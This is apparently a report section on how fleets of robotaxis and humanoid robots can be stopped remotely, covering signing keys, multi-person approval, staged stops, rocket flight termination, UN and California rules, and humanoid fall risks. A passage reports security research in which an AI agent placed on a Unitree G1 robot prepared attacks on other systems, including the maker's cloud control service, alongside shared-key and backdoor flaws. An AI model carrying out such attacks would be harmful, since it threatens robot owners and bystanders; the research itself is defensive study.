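Uptane divides signing work among several roles so that the theft of one key need not endanger the whole system, according to an earlier version of the Uptane standard. It builds on a general method, The Update Framework, which *ASSURED* (2018) summarises. A root key certifies the keys of the other main roles, and its owners should keep it physically disconnected from the internet. Uptane adds a "director" server that specifies which software each vehicle should have, while a separate server holds the signed software. If a car checks both servers' signatures, an attacker who takes over the director cannot make it accept invented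 software.

Some small control units check only the director's signature, which Uptane allows. If the separate brake controller described earlier were one of these, anyone who stole the director's key could replace its software. The component that carries out a stop when everything else has failed should make the full set of checks, even if it needs a more expensive chip.

Separation is harder for the stop key than for the update keys. Engineers can take a day to fetch an offline key for an update, but a stop order cannot wait, so its key must be available at all hours and is more exposed. The operator can compensate by limiting what a thief could do with it. Uptane's deployment advice suggests a separate key server that performs only two simple operations for the director. A stop server could likewise sign only stop orders. UniSUF, an update system described in *Towards a Formal Verification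 of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025), also keeps its signing service apart from the store of keys for decrypting software and unlocking control units.

These designs protect updates, so using them for stop orders is an extrapolation. They also have weaknesses. *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles*, a 2019 survey, cited two studies that found Uptane vulnerable to rollback, in which an attacker installs old software that the manufacturer once signed. A rollback could restore a stop function with a known fault.

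### Approval by several people

Requiring two people to approve a shutdown order protects against a stolen password, a dishonest employee and an accidental click, but the order can't take effect until both people respond.

In an example with invented figures, an attacker has a 1 percent chance each year of gaining control of any one key-holder's key, and the operator can reach any one holder in time in 90 percent of emergencies. The example assumes that the holders are independent of one another.

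| Approvals needed | Chance that an attacker can send an order | Chance that a genuine order goes out |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1% | 90% |
| Two of two | 0.01% | 81% |
| Two of three | About 0.03% | 97.2% |

When two of three keys are required, an attacker must obtain at least two. If each key has an independent 0.01 chance of being compromised, the probability of this is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or 0.000298. If each holder has an independent 0.9 chance of being reachable, the probability of reaching at least two is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³, or 0.972.

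Requiring both of two approvers is often a poor choice. If the operator has two real emergencies a year, the second approver causes 0.18 more missed orders a year and prevents about 0.01 false ones. That is worthwhile only if a false stop does more than 18 times as much harm as a missed one. Requiring any two of three approvers leads to fewer missed orders and fewer false ones than relying on a single approver, but the operator must pay extra people to be on call.

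All of this depends on the holders being independent, which they are not if they share a login system. Suppose all three approve orders through the same company login, and an attacker has a 1 percent chance of taking it over. Doing so would let the attacker approve orders as all three. The chance of a forged order then rises from 0.03 percent to about 1.03 percent, slightly worse than with one holder whose key does not depend on the login. The shared system could also fail when the operator wants to clear the streets, for example in a blackout. If it is down in 5 percent of emergencies, the chance that a genuine order goes out falls from 97.2 percent to about 92 percent.

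Each holder should therefore have a separate hardware key that works without the company login, and each car should check for two signatures itself. According to *ASSURED*, The Update Framework already lets the receiving device require a minimum number of signatures. If the backend counts the approvals and then signs the order with a single key, anyone who steals that key can skip the approvals.

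Giving two supervisors separate keys doesn't make their decisions fully independent. A convincing fake call from the police could persuade both as easily as one, particularly if the second trusts the first. The second should check the reason for the stop with a different source, though this takes time.

### Limits on size and stops in stages

An operator can limit how many cars one order reaches, or send the order in stages so that someone has time to cancel a mistake. The table compares four ways of stopping 1,000 moving cars. Extra driving is the total time cars spend on the road while waiting their turn to stop. The last column assumes that a colleague notices a false order and cancels it just before the first minute ends.

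| Method | Extra driving after a genuine order | Cars halted by a false order |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | None | 1,000 |
| 20 cars, then the rest a minute later | 16 hours | 20 |
| Five areas of 200 cars, two minutes apart | 67 hours | 200 |
| 50 cars a minute | 158 hours | 50 |

A short pause after stopping the first 20 cars is clearly better here than a steady limit of 50 a minute. It protects more cars from a false order and adds about a tenth as much extra driving, but it works only if somebody is watching those 20 cars. Stopping by area lets field crews concentrate on one district and lets the control room clear the streets around hospitals before it halts cars elsewhere. That suits a storm, but 67 hours of extra driving is hard to defend if the cars have stopped detecting pedestrians.

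The number of approvals could also depend on the size of the order. Any one of the three key-holders could halt up to 20 cars, while a larger order would need two of them. On the invented figures, the operator could then send a small order in 99.9 percent of emergencies. An attacker would have about a 3 percent chance of being able to halt a small group of cars, a disruption that a city could probably cope with.

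A limit on how many vehicles one order can stop is weak if only the console enforces it, because an intruder in the backend can send 50 small orders in a row. The cars cannot enforce it themselves, because a car cannot tell how many others have received the same command. The operator could enforce the limit outside the backend by dividing the fleet into groups with different stop keys, so that a thief with one key could stop only one group. A legitimate fleet-wide stop would then need every group's key, and if the operator lost one, that group would keep running.

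### On-board refusal of an unsafe stop

A car can also check a stop order against its surroundings. If it is on a level crossing or across a fire station's driveway, it might drive a little farther before stopping. This reduces the harm from false orders and from genuine ones that arrive at a bad moment.

The refusal may be wrong. The operator may no longer trust the software that judges whether a stop is safe, and an attacker who has altered that software could make it refuse every order. A car should therefore be able to postpone a stop only until the ten-second timer suggested earlier expires and the separate brake controller takes over. Ten seconds is usually enough, since a car 5 metres long and driving at 30 km/h needs 3 seconds to clear a 20-metre crossing. The car should also report why it waited.

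Checking a fixed list of forbidden stopping places on a map requires no camera and no judgement about other road users, so the brake controller could do it even if the driving software had crashed. The list would be useless if the car had the wrong position, as the Cruise car did in October 2023.

### A second channel

A second stop channel can make either missed stops or false stops rarer, depending on how the car combines the two channels. Suppose each channel independently has a 1 percent chance of failing to deliver a genuine order and a 1 percent chance of being taken over by an attacker. If the car stops on an order from either channel, the chance of missing a genuine order falls to 0.01 percent, because both channels would have to fail, but the chance that an attacker can force a stop rises to about 2 percent. If the car requires the same order from both channels, the chance of missing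 a genuine order is about 2 percent and the chance that an attacker can force a stop is 0.01 percent.

Obeying either channel is the better rule for orders that cover only a few cars or cars in a depot, where a false stop does little damage. The choice is harder for a thousand cars in traffic. An operator could let the second channel, perhaps a satellite link, carry only the gentler order to pull over and park. An intruder on that channel could still take the fleet out of service, but most of the cars would end up at the kerb.

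The channels should also have separate keys and logins, as well as the separate servers and power that any backup link needs.

### What rocket ranges do

Rocket engineers have long faced the same choice. A flight termination system lets a safety official on the ground shut down or destroy a rocket that strays towards people. A missed command could kill them, and a false one destroys a healthy rocket.

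American regulators set targets for both errors. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 417.301* and the sections that follow it require the ground system that sends the command to have a predicted reliability of 0.999, at 95 percent confidence, and a probability below 1 in 10 million of sending an unwanted command during a flight. No single fault may block a needed command or cause an unwanted one. The system must also have independent transmitters and switch to the second automatically if the first shows signs of failing. These rules are older, and a Federal Register (2025) notice on the newer ones distinguishes "highly reliable" flight safety systems from "reduced reliability" ones.

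The limit on unwanted commands is much stricter than the limit on missed ones. A missed command matters only if the rocket goes astray. If one rocket in 20 did (a made-up rate for illustration), a reliability of 0.999 would allow a missed termination on one flight in 20,000, which is 500 times the limit for an unwanted command.

Duplicating the equipment that receives the command, while keeping a barrier against accidents, partly solves the problem. Each of the Space Shuttle's two booster rockets had two antennas and two receivers but a single safe-and-arm device, according to NASA's *Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems*. Such a device prevents the explosives from firing until somebody has armed it. A fleet operator could similarly require an "arm" message followed by a "stop" message, but both would have to arrive. If each message independently gets through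 99 percent of the time, both get through about 98 percent of the time.

Stop commands can also be encrypted in flight termination, a field with very demanding reliability rules. Honeywell's product page *EFTR80-1 Enhanced Flight Termination Receiver* describes a unit for rockets, missiles and drones that decrypts its commands.

Duplication and encryption do not prevent a false stop that an authorised official orders on bad information. Four minutes into the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron rocket, in May 2017, ground equipment briefly lost contact with the rocket at an altitude of 224 kilometres, and safety officials ended the flight as their procedures required. The on-board system shut down the engines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017). According to Rocket Lab's account in SpaceNews, a contractor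 had misconfigured the equipment, and the company's own data showed that the rocket was on course.

Data from Rocket Lab's own equipment would have saved the flight if the officials had had time to check it and permission to rely on it. Likewise, when control room operators can no longer see their cars on screen, they should check whether a passenger app or a street camera shows the cars driving normally before ordering a stop.

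#### Where the comparison breaks down

Before a launch, staff evacuate the area around the pad and warn ships and aircraft to keep away, so debris from a destroyed rocket should fall where there are few or no people. Nobody clears the streets before a fleet-wide stop, so a false order immediately endangers passengers, cyclists and anyone waiting for an ambulance. However, a false stop is easier to reverse than the destruction of a rocket, because most halted cars can drive again within minutes.

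A robotaxi's stop channel also has to stay live all year, whereas the crew monitoring a rocket can switch off its termination system after a matter of minutes, once the rocket no longer threatens anyone. If a channel had a 1 in 10 million chance of sending an unwanted command in any ten-minute period, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 0.5 percent. The reliability target is also harder to rely on across a large fleet. If each car's link had a reliability of 0.999, an order to 1,000 cars would still miss one on average.

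Federal rules require an end-to-end test of a rocket's command system for each launch, as close to the flight as practical, and this practice transfers well to fleets. An operator could stop a few parked cars in the depot every night, using the real keys and approvers. The operator would then find problems such as an expired certificate or an unanswered phone before an emergency.

### What the United Nations regulations require

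Two United Nations regulations partly address this problem for road vehicles. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers cybersecurity. Before an authority can approve a vehicle type, the manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its system of managing cyber risks. The manufacturer must also assess a long list of threats, and the authority must test samples of the defences. Regulation No. 156 covers software updates and the systems that manage them, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority.

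The threat list in Regulation 155 includes most of the attacks that matter for a stop channel:

- abuse of privileges by staff
- an attack that stops a backend server from providing services that vehicles rely on
- replayed messages
- theft of the keys that protect software updates
- manipulation of functions that operate vehicle systems remotely, such as an immobiliser

The matching defences are mostly broad. Vehicles must verify that messages are authentic and unaltered, and companies must give staff only the access they need. Backend servers that are critical to a service must have recovery measures in case of an outage. The only requirement for remote functions is that "security controls" apply to systems with remote access.

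A manufacturer could meet all these requirements and still have a stop channel that is too slow, because the regulation sets no time limit for a genuine order to take effect. It also doesn't limit how many vehicles one command may reach. Manufacturers must consider both the abuse of remote functions and the loss of backend services, but the regulation doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. The rules for rockets are better in this respect because they set a number for each kind of failure.

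Responsibility is also unclear. The regulation addresses the manufacturer, but a different company may run the control room. Manufacturers must manage risks from suppliers and service providers, whereas a taxi firm that buys the cars is usually their customer. An approval authority that examined only the vehicle and its maker's servers could miss a weak login at the fleet operator.

### The switch that disconnects a car

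In *KILL SWITCH* (2019), the Los Angeles advocacy group Consumer Watchdog proposed a much simpler defence. Every connected car would have a physical switch, costing about 50 cents, that let the driver disconnect the car from the internet. Unlike a remote stop, this "kill switch" would cut the connection and leave the car running.

In most connected cars, the entertainment unit has a mobile connection and a link to the internal network that serves the engine and brakes. An attacker who gets into the entertainment unit can try to reach that network, and can repeat the attack on every car with the same software. The report's long-term remedy is an "air gap", meaning no electronic connection between the unit and the network. It estimates that half the cars on the road would have one only after about 18 years, so it recommends the switch in the meantime. The switch would be most useful after a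 mass attack, when people could use it to disconnect their cars and start driving again.

The group based the report on work with unnamed engineers, 20 of them according to Ohnsman (2019), *Safety Group Says A 50-Cent ‘Kill Switch’ Curbs Security Risk*. The report's best-known figure, about 3,000 deaths in a rush-hour attack, is weaker than its account of the wiring. It assumes three million affected cars and one death per 1,000 of them. The report's own estimate from ordinary accident statistics is one per 4,500, or about 670 deaths. The group raised the rate to allow for an attacker's intent to kill and for overwhelmed emergency services, which is reasonable but also a guess. Three weeks after Ohnsman's article, two senators asked the federal road safety regulator what it was doing about such weaknesses, according to EPIC's *Senators Press NHTSA on Dangers of Internet-Connected Cars* (2019).

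The usual objection to disconnecting a car is that the car can no longer receive security updates over the air. Consumer Watchdog replies that a mechanic should install and check any change to safety-critical software. That is slower, but it works for a car that somebody can drive to a garage.

The report's proposal is meant for ordinary cars and does not carry over to driverless ones. Disconnecting a driverless car from the network blocks the attacker's way in, but it also cuts off the remote stop and remote assistance, and there may be nobody on board to press the switch. If a passenger does press it, the car either follows its link-loss rule, which may halt it in the road, or keeps driving with no way for anyone to stop it remotely. Disconnection also would not remove malicious software already in the car. The report describes "sleeper" software that activates on a set date, and the operator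 could not order a disconnected robotaxi to stop when that date came.

The switch is more useful in the depot, where staff could disconnect parked cars after an attack, check their software and reconnect them in small groups. On the road, a version of the air gap might work if the separate brake controller had a receiver that accepted only signed stop orders. The operator could then disconnect everything else and still stop the car. An attacker who broke into that receiver could cause false stops, but could not steer the car or alter its software.

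## Stopping humanoid and other mobile robots

A stopped car stays in place without power, but a two-legged robot needs power to stand. A shutdown order could therefore make the robot fall on someone beside it. Digit 5, a warehouse humanoid that the American company Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*.

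### Why a halted humanoid can still fall

An industrial robot arm is usually safe once its joints are braked and its power is off. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, warns that this does not hold for humanoids. A humanoid with locked joints may stay up if its centre of mass is above its feet, but in mid-stride it often isn't, so engineers have to assume that a locked pose is unstable.

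A bystander would have little time to move away from a falling robot. In a rough calculation that treats Digit 5 as a rigid, uniform pole of height *h* pivoting at its foot, a fall from a lean of 5 degrees would take about 1.3 seconds, less than the 1.5 seconds allowed earlier for a driver to react. The robot's head would hit the floor at √(3*gh*), or about 26 km/h, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Its legs would probably fold, so it might slump instead of toppling, but it could still trap a child or a pet underneath.

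The danger depends on the robot's shape. A 15-kilogram four-legged robot with its centre of mass 30 centimetres above the ground would release about 4 percent as much energy in a fall as Digit 5. Humanoids with a wide and heavy enough wheeled base can stop much as a car does, but robots that balance on two wheels cannot.

### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. Schneider Electric, which makes such equipment, defines them as follows:

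- Category 0 removes power from the motors immediately. Engineers call this an uncontrolled stop.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled stop, then removes it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists all three for the company's robot arms. An arm on a fixed base can use any of them without falling over, but their results differ greatly for a humanoid.

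| Situation | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing on a flat floor | It slumps or topples | Safe if it sits or kneels before the power goes | It stays up until the battery runs down |
| On stairs | It falls, perhaps to the bottom | It must reach a landing or find a pose that holds on the steps | It can wait, but a slip or a push may bring it down |
| Carrying a load near a person | Robot and load may both land on the person | It must put the load down and sit without touching the person | The person can step away, while the robot's motors heat up under the load |

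*Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor, rules out Category 2 for shutdowns in case of danger, even though that category looks best in the table, at least for the first few minutes. The rule makes sense for ordinary machinery, because a motor with power can start again by mistake. But it leaves a humanoid in an emergency with only the other two categories, which both end with the power off.

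A Category 1 stop can work if the robot reaches a pose it can hold without power before its power is cut. An arm's stop is complete when its joints stop moving, but a humanoid standing still must still get into such a pose. If a timer cuts the power after two seconds and sitting down takes four, the robot falls halfway through. The controller should therefore wait until the robot reaches the pose before cutting power, with a longer timer as a fallback.

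A robot on stairs may have no such pose within reach. It then has to complete something like a car's minimal risk manoeuvre, which would take ten seconds if it had ten steps left and took one a second. The robot's movements as it stops can also hurt someone. Many safety standards prohibit stops that create new hazards, but Prather and Keller note that a humanoid may have to recoil or swing part of its body to stay upright. They suggest that a robot near a person should stand so that it would fall away from them if it lost power.

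#### What a fleet-wide order adds

Suppose a warehouse operator sends a stop order to 150 humanoids, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of falling instead of sitting down. The chance that at least one falls is 78 percent. If each robot's chance of falling is only 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one falls is still 14 percent. An operator who would accept either rate for a single robot should still clear people from the floor before testing a stop on the whole fleet.

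Keeping the power on would only postpone the problem. Digit 5 has a 90-minute battery. If 100 robots had charges spread evenly from empty to full and used as much power standing as working, one would run out every 54 seconds. Standing probably uses less power, so they would last longer, but each would still need to sit down before its charge ran too low.

The hardest case is a bad software update that impairs balance, because a humanoid needs working balance software to sit down. By contrast, a separate controller can brake a car after its driving software has crashed. A factory can handle a humanoid's failure more easily than a city can, because it can send everyone out of the area, as rocket ranges do, and then cut the power.

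### How Agility changed Digit's stops

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a safety device that made robots fall. Up to the third generation of Digit, a remote emergency stop was the only safety-rated protection. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, and the robot fell when communication failed. Agility does not give the number of falls.

In March 2025 Agility Robotics announced changes for the next version of Digit. An onboard safety controller could intervene if the main software made a bad decision, and a category 1 stop brought the robot to rest in a controlled way, including when communication was lost. The changes also included an emergency stop on the robot and a wireless handheld controller.

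The change moved the decision about how to respond to a lost link into the robot, which controls its own power and balance. It also shows how the passive stop used in industrial radio controls would have to work on a humanoid. The robot should sit down when the signal disappears, because cutting its power immediately could make it fall whenever the radio fails.

In its account, Agility does not specify which lost connection triggers the stop. It could be the link to the handheld controller, the building's Wi-Fi or the connection to Agility Arc, the cloud platform that Agility Robotics (2024) introduced for deploying and managing Digit fleets. Losing the link to a handheld controller would presumably stop one robot or a few, while a stop tied to the cloud connection could halt Digits at every site at once.

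Making a machine stop when it no longer receives a signal is still easier to justify in a warehouse than on a public road. A robot that sits down behind a barrier doesn't block ambulances, so an unnecessary stop mainly interrupts work, as long as the robot doesn't fall.

#### What a safety rating covers

According to The Robot Report, Digit's safety controller provides functions that meet Performance Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots. This level corresponds to one dangerous failure every one million to ten million hours. Prather and Keller argue that such rates suit fairly simple functions but describe balance poorly, because balance also depends on the floor, the load and any push the robot receives. When they wrote, no standard test for balance existed.

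A Performance Level d rating is good evidence that the controller will trigger a stop, but much weaker evidence that the robot will stay upright while stopping. If a robot makes one controlled stop an hour and loses its balance in one of every 10,000 stops, it would fall 100 times in a million hours, which is 100 times the upper limit for that level.

#### A stop that nobody can change over the internet

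A person next to a humanoid needs a stop that works without a network and that an intruder cannot disable through an update. A button on the robot's body, wired to the motor power, would meet both conditions. But on a standing robot it produces a category 0 stop, which cuts motor power immediately, and the robot could fall on the person who pressed it. A handheld controller lets the person stand farther away, but it depends on a radio link.

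Agility's on-robot button and separate controller provide part of this protection. *Built for the Real World* does not state whether the company can change the controller's software remotely, or whether the category 1 stop depends on balance software that the company can change. If it does, a bad update could make the button dangerous to press even though the button still works.

A manufacturer could reduce this dependence by giving the robot a small, fixed programme that only lowers it to the floor. It could also make the unpowered joints resist movement, so that the legs fold slowly. Neither method would reliably prevent a fall on stairs.

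Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, criticised the whole humanoid industry at a trade show, saying "we don't even have the basic" red button that stops a robot (Tech Briefs, 2025). Agility had announced its own button that year, so the remark also helped its sales pitch, but its robots' early falls support the point that a stop button is hard to get right on a legged robot.

### The draft standard for balancing robots

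A new international standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. The definition covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots, so the standard's scope does not depend on what counts as a humanoid.

According to the proposal, as published by the British standards body BSI, existing rules leave a gap. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, the one for industrial robots does not address the risks of moving around, and the one for personal care robots does not apply in industry. Prather and Keller found one American standard, R15.08-1, whose scope could include legged robots, but it treats tipping over as a problem of heavy or badly placed loads.

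ISO's public summary covers the draft's scope but not its requirements for stopping. The committee draft was under consultation in June 2026. A parallel European project began in January, according to DIN, the German standards body. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3 expects publication around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard. Franklin said one of the new hazards they have to consider is that a robot may fall when it loses power.

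The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not cover humanoids in homes or shops, where the people nearby have no training and nobody can easily clear the area. It also will not cover robots that rely solely on a human operator to control their speed and direction. ISO plans a second part on how companies integrate the robots into their sites, which seems a more natural place for rules about stopping many of them at once.

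### How much experience there is

Agility's robots work in nine customer facilities and have logged more than 65,000 hours, according to *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg article carried by Claims Journal. Waymo's 4,000 cars would log about as many hours in one day if each drove for 16 hours. The article doesn't give the number of robots, but Agility's 2025 revenue of about $1.8 million suggests a small fleet.

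That experience also comes from robots separated from people. Agility writes that every humanoid it has deployed works behind physical barriers. Digit 5 is meant to work near people without barriers, and it can stop or sit down when someone comes too close. But according to techAU, early access is due only in the first half of 2027, so the robot had no record of ordinary commercial use when Agility announced it.

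Chinese fleets may grow faster. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a government programme that aims for deployment capacity "at the 10,000-unit scale" by the end of 2026. The target is for capacity rather than robots in use. The robots would presumably come from many manufacturers, each with its own servers, so no single shutdown order would reach them all.

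A draft Chinese guideline described in the same article proposes a standard system of unique identifiers for humanoids. These could help in an emergency at a site with robots from several manufacturers, where staff need a reliable way to specify which machine should stop. They would not by themselves create a common stop command.

The closest evidence here of a remote stop going wrong comes from Agility's communication failures, but it concerns falls of an early design and includes no figures. It cannot be used to estimate, for example, how many humanoids would sit down successfully in a fleet-wide stop or how long staff would need to get the others upright. Calculations like the ones above can show what to measure, but their inputs are guesses until an operator runs the test and publishes the results.

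### Security research on Unitree robots

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found a security flaw in the G1, a humanoid made by Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer of humanoid and four-legged robots. The flaw is in the short-range wireless connection that owners use to set up the robot, and someone nearby could use it to take full control of the robot's computer. All units shared the same built-in keys, so a method that worked on one would probably work on others.

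The G1 also sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. In a second case study, the researchers put an AI agent on the robot and had it prepare attacks on other systems, with the manufacturer's cloud control service as an example target. They describe only the preparation. Taking over that service would be a much bigger step, and the most important one for a fleet, because whoever controlled the service might be able to send commands to many robots.

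Neither case study is about stopping robots. Full control of the main computer would probably let an intruder halt a G1 or make it ignore a stop that passes through that computer. A stop that acts through separate electronics might still work. Halting a two-legged robot is more serious than halting a car, because the robot can fall if the intruder shuts off its motors.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, links the set-up flaw to a public vulnerability register entry covering the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids. A separate entry for the older Go1 describes a backdoor that allowed remote surveillance without a login.

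The survey also raises the possibility that an infected robot could infect other Unitree robots within wireless range. As a hypothetical example, if each infected robot infected one more every ten minutes, a group of 150 in one building would all be infected in under 80 minutes. The operator's backend might not detect the spread, because the attack would travel directly between robots. Robots in another city would be out of range unless somebody moved an infected one there.

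Despite these findings, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the Unitree G1's security architecture the most mature they have seen in commercial robotics, and *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) describes two layers of encryption alongside critical vulnerabilities. This suggests that other commercial robots may be easier to break into. Research on robot cybersecurity is also thin. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less attention to cybersecurity and standards.

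### Delivery robots on pavements

A small delivery robot on four or six wheels stays upright when it loses power, but it can still get in people's way, especially those who cannot step around it. If a robot 60 centimetres wide stops in the middle of a pavement 1.8 metres wide, it leaves 60 centimetres on each side, which is too narrow for a typical wheelchair. If it stops at the edge of the pavement, it leaves 1.2 metres on one side.

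A robot should take a few extra seconds to move to the edge of the pavement before stopping, as a car should pull over in a wide lane. The side by the wall is usually better, because a robot at the kerb can block a crossing ramp or the door of a parked car. A robot told to stop while on a pedestrian crossing should finish crossing first, unless it detects that its sensors may be unreliable.

ISO technical report 4448-1 covers robots in pedestrian areas, including legged ones. Prather and Keller highlight its "shy distance", the minimum distance a robot should try to keep from bystanders who are not paying attention to it. A robot can keep this distance while it is moving, but once it has stopped on a narrow pavement, pedestrians have to come closer to get past.

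A stopped robot can be much easier to recover than a car, because one adult could push a light one aside. Locked wheels would make that difficult, so a sensible design would let the wheels turn when somebody pushes the robot on level ground and keep them locked on a slope. This would also make the robot easier to steal, so an operator might let it roll only a few metres.

### When the maker's servers close

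A company can stop its robots by closing the servers they depend on, without sending a command. The robots lose their connection as they would in an ordinary outage, but permanently. A robot designed to stop when it loses contact stays stopped, while one that needs its servers only for new tasks finishes the last task it received and then stays idle. Owners of Moxie, a companion robot for children that relied on its maker's servers, faced the prospect of their robots no longer working when the company closed.

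The risk is real because many companies in the industry are young. Agility made an operating loss of $140 million in 2025, though it has raised $500 million and reports about $300 million in multi-year orders. Its customers also use the Arc platform to connect Digit to their warehouse systems, so they have reason to ask how much work Digit could do without Arc.

Redundant servers do not help if the company that pays for all of them shuts down. Customers could instead require the company to supply software for running the essential services on their own premises, along with the keys to authorise their robots. The company has to hand these over while it still has staff, because a robot that accepts only its maker's signature will reject a replacement server. Keeping the robots running also creates a security problem, since nobody may be left to fix their flaws.

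## Laws that require or order fleet stops

Laws can require companies to be able to stop their vehicles remotely, require vehicles to cope when their connection fails, or let officials order vehicles out of an area or off the road. California has rules of all these kinds, but none is designed to halt every car in a moving fleet at once.

The emergency rules come from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), which became law in September 2024. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then wrote detailed regulations and adopted them on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers vehicles in commercial service, and Article 3.7 covers testing. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026). They apply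 to driverless vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), including robotaxis but not the heavy driverless trucks that the same regulations now allow.

### What a company must be able to do

A company must run a dedicated emergency telephone line whenever its cars are on public roads, with enough staff to answer calls within 30 seconds. An official near a car must also be able to reach someone within 30 seconds through the car's voice device. The company's remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs.

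The 30-second limit applies only to answering the call, and the regulations set no deadline for moving the car. The limit is still much shorter than the waits San Francisco's staff had during the December 2025 blackout. It has no exception for busy days, so if ten officers call within the same half minute, the company needs ten people free to answer.

The May 2024 version of the bill would have required whoever answered to be aware of all the company's cars on public roads. The adopted wording refers only to "the autonomous vehicle". The change is understandable, because nobody can follow thousands of cars at once. But in a mass stoppage, an officer needs someone who can see every car at the junction.

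The regulations also extend a testing rule to commercial service. The rule says a remote assistant must be able to stop a car in its lane and keep it there. A console that handles one car at a time would satisfy it, but at ten seconds per car, one person using that console would need about 2 hours and 47 minutes to stop 1,000 cars.

The California DMV's April announcement lists access to manual override systems among the regulations' requirements, but the adopted text applies only to cars that have such a system. In those cars, the system must let police and firefighters immobilise or move the car. An earlier version of the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* would have made the system compulsory. Leaving it optional makes sense for cars without a steering wheel, but an officer beside such a car depends on the company's remote staff and, if the network is down, on a tow truck.

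An officer also needs to know whether a stopped car will stay still. San Francisco's transport agency had told the department that this was hard to judge. The May 2024 bill would have required each car to signal, at a distance of at least 100 feet (30 metres) in front and behind, that its driving system was off and it would remain stationary. The adopted deployment rules require only an indicator inside the cabin that shows when the driving system is engaged. An officer can usually infer that from the empty driver's seat, so the external signal would have been more useful.

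### What the law requires when the link fails

The California DMV requires a company to monitor each driverless car and its communication link continuously, using a redundant network. The company must describe the backups and on-board capabilities available if the link degrades or fails, and how staff will deal with a car that has stopped for that reason.

The regulations let a company choose what its cars do when they lose contact, provided the department accepts its description. The cars could stop immediately, finish their trips, or drive on briefly and then park. A separate provision covers driving system failures that endanger people. It requires the company to describe how the car comes to a controlled stop and, as far as practicable, moves a safe distance from active lanes. This provision may not apply when a car's modem fails but its driving system still works.

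The redundant network would not help in a server failure like Cruise's in June 2022.

The best response differs between a quiet street and an elevated motorway, which is a good reason to leave the details to the manufacturer. But the department could have set a minimum without choosing a design, by requiring a car that has lost its link but can still drive to leave the traffic lane where there is somewhere to go.

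Two provisions in the January draft of the testing rules could give the department better information than the public has. One requires a company to report the average and maximum delay between a car and its remote assistant, and to describe how it tested that its operations can tolerate those delays. The other requires it to explain how it assigns requests for help and decides how many assistants to have available. The draft sets no minimum staffing level. The department would still have to ask how many requests per car the staff could handle in an unusually busy hour.

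Germany's regulation for remotely driven cars and the United Nations' Regulation No. 185, which is not yet in force, mostly have the same gap. Britain and the European Union are parties to the agreement behind the UN regulation, but the United States and China are not.

China's draft national standard of June 2026 would require cars to handle lost communication on their own, which addresses the problem more directly than California's rules do. Its value will depend on whether a car can meet the standard by stopping in its lane, as the Wuhan cars did.

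### Emergency geofencing messages

Officials including dispatchers, first responders and police officers can send a company an emergency geofencing message to keep its vehicles out of an area. The company has two minutes to send the instruction to its fleet.

The two-minute limit applies only to sending the direction, so a company that meets it has complied even if some of its cars are still inside the area. An earlier draft would have prohibited driverless cars from operating in the area until the agency allowed them back. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department says it dropped this wording after commenters objected that it went beyond the law.

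The California DMV's announcement is stricter than the regulation. Under the announcement, any car already inside the zone "must exit", no others may enter, and violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension. A company whose car stayed inside could reply that it had sent the direction on time. The department might still act on other grounds, for example if it judged that the cars posed an imminent hazard.

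Suppose firefighters want to clear the streets around a burning building. A car that is a kilometre outside the boundary when the message arrives can reach it in two minutes at 30 km/h, before the company has to act. A car near the centre at that point needs three more minutes to get out if it has to drive another kilometre at 20 km/h. Robotaxis could still be moving through the area five minutes after the message, even if the company complies fully. A car that is stuck or out of contact will stay longer.

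The message also can't be used to make cars pull over and stay put, which a fire crew might prefer because cars leaving an area use its streets. An official who wants the cars to stop has to ask the company, which has no two-minute deadline for such a request.

Each message has a time limit that the official sets and can extend. In an earlier draft, the area stayed closed until the agency that had closed it cleared it. If an official now forgets to extend the limit, robotaxis may return while hoses still lie across the street. The earlier rule was probably safer, because forgetting to lift a closure would mostly have inconvenienced passengers by keeping robotaxis off an open street, although many outdated closures could have stayed in place.

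If officials had sent a geofencing message early in the afternoon of the San Francisco blackout, it could have kept most of the fleet away from the dark junctions. By 6 pm, it would have been too late for many cars, which were already stuck waiting for help.

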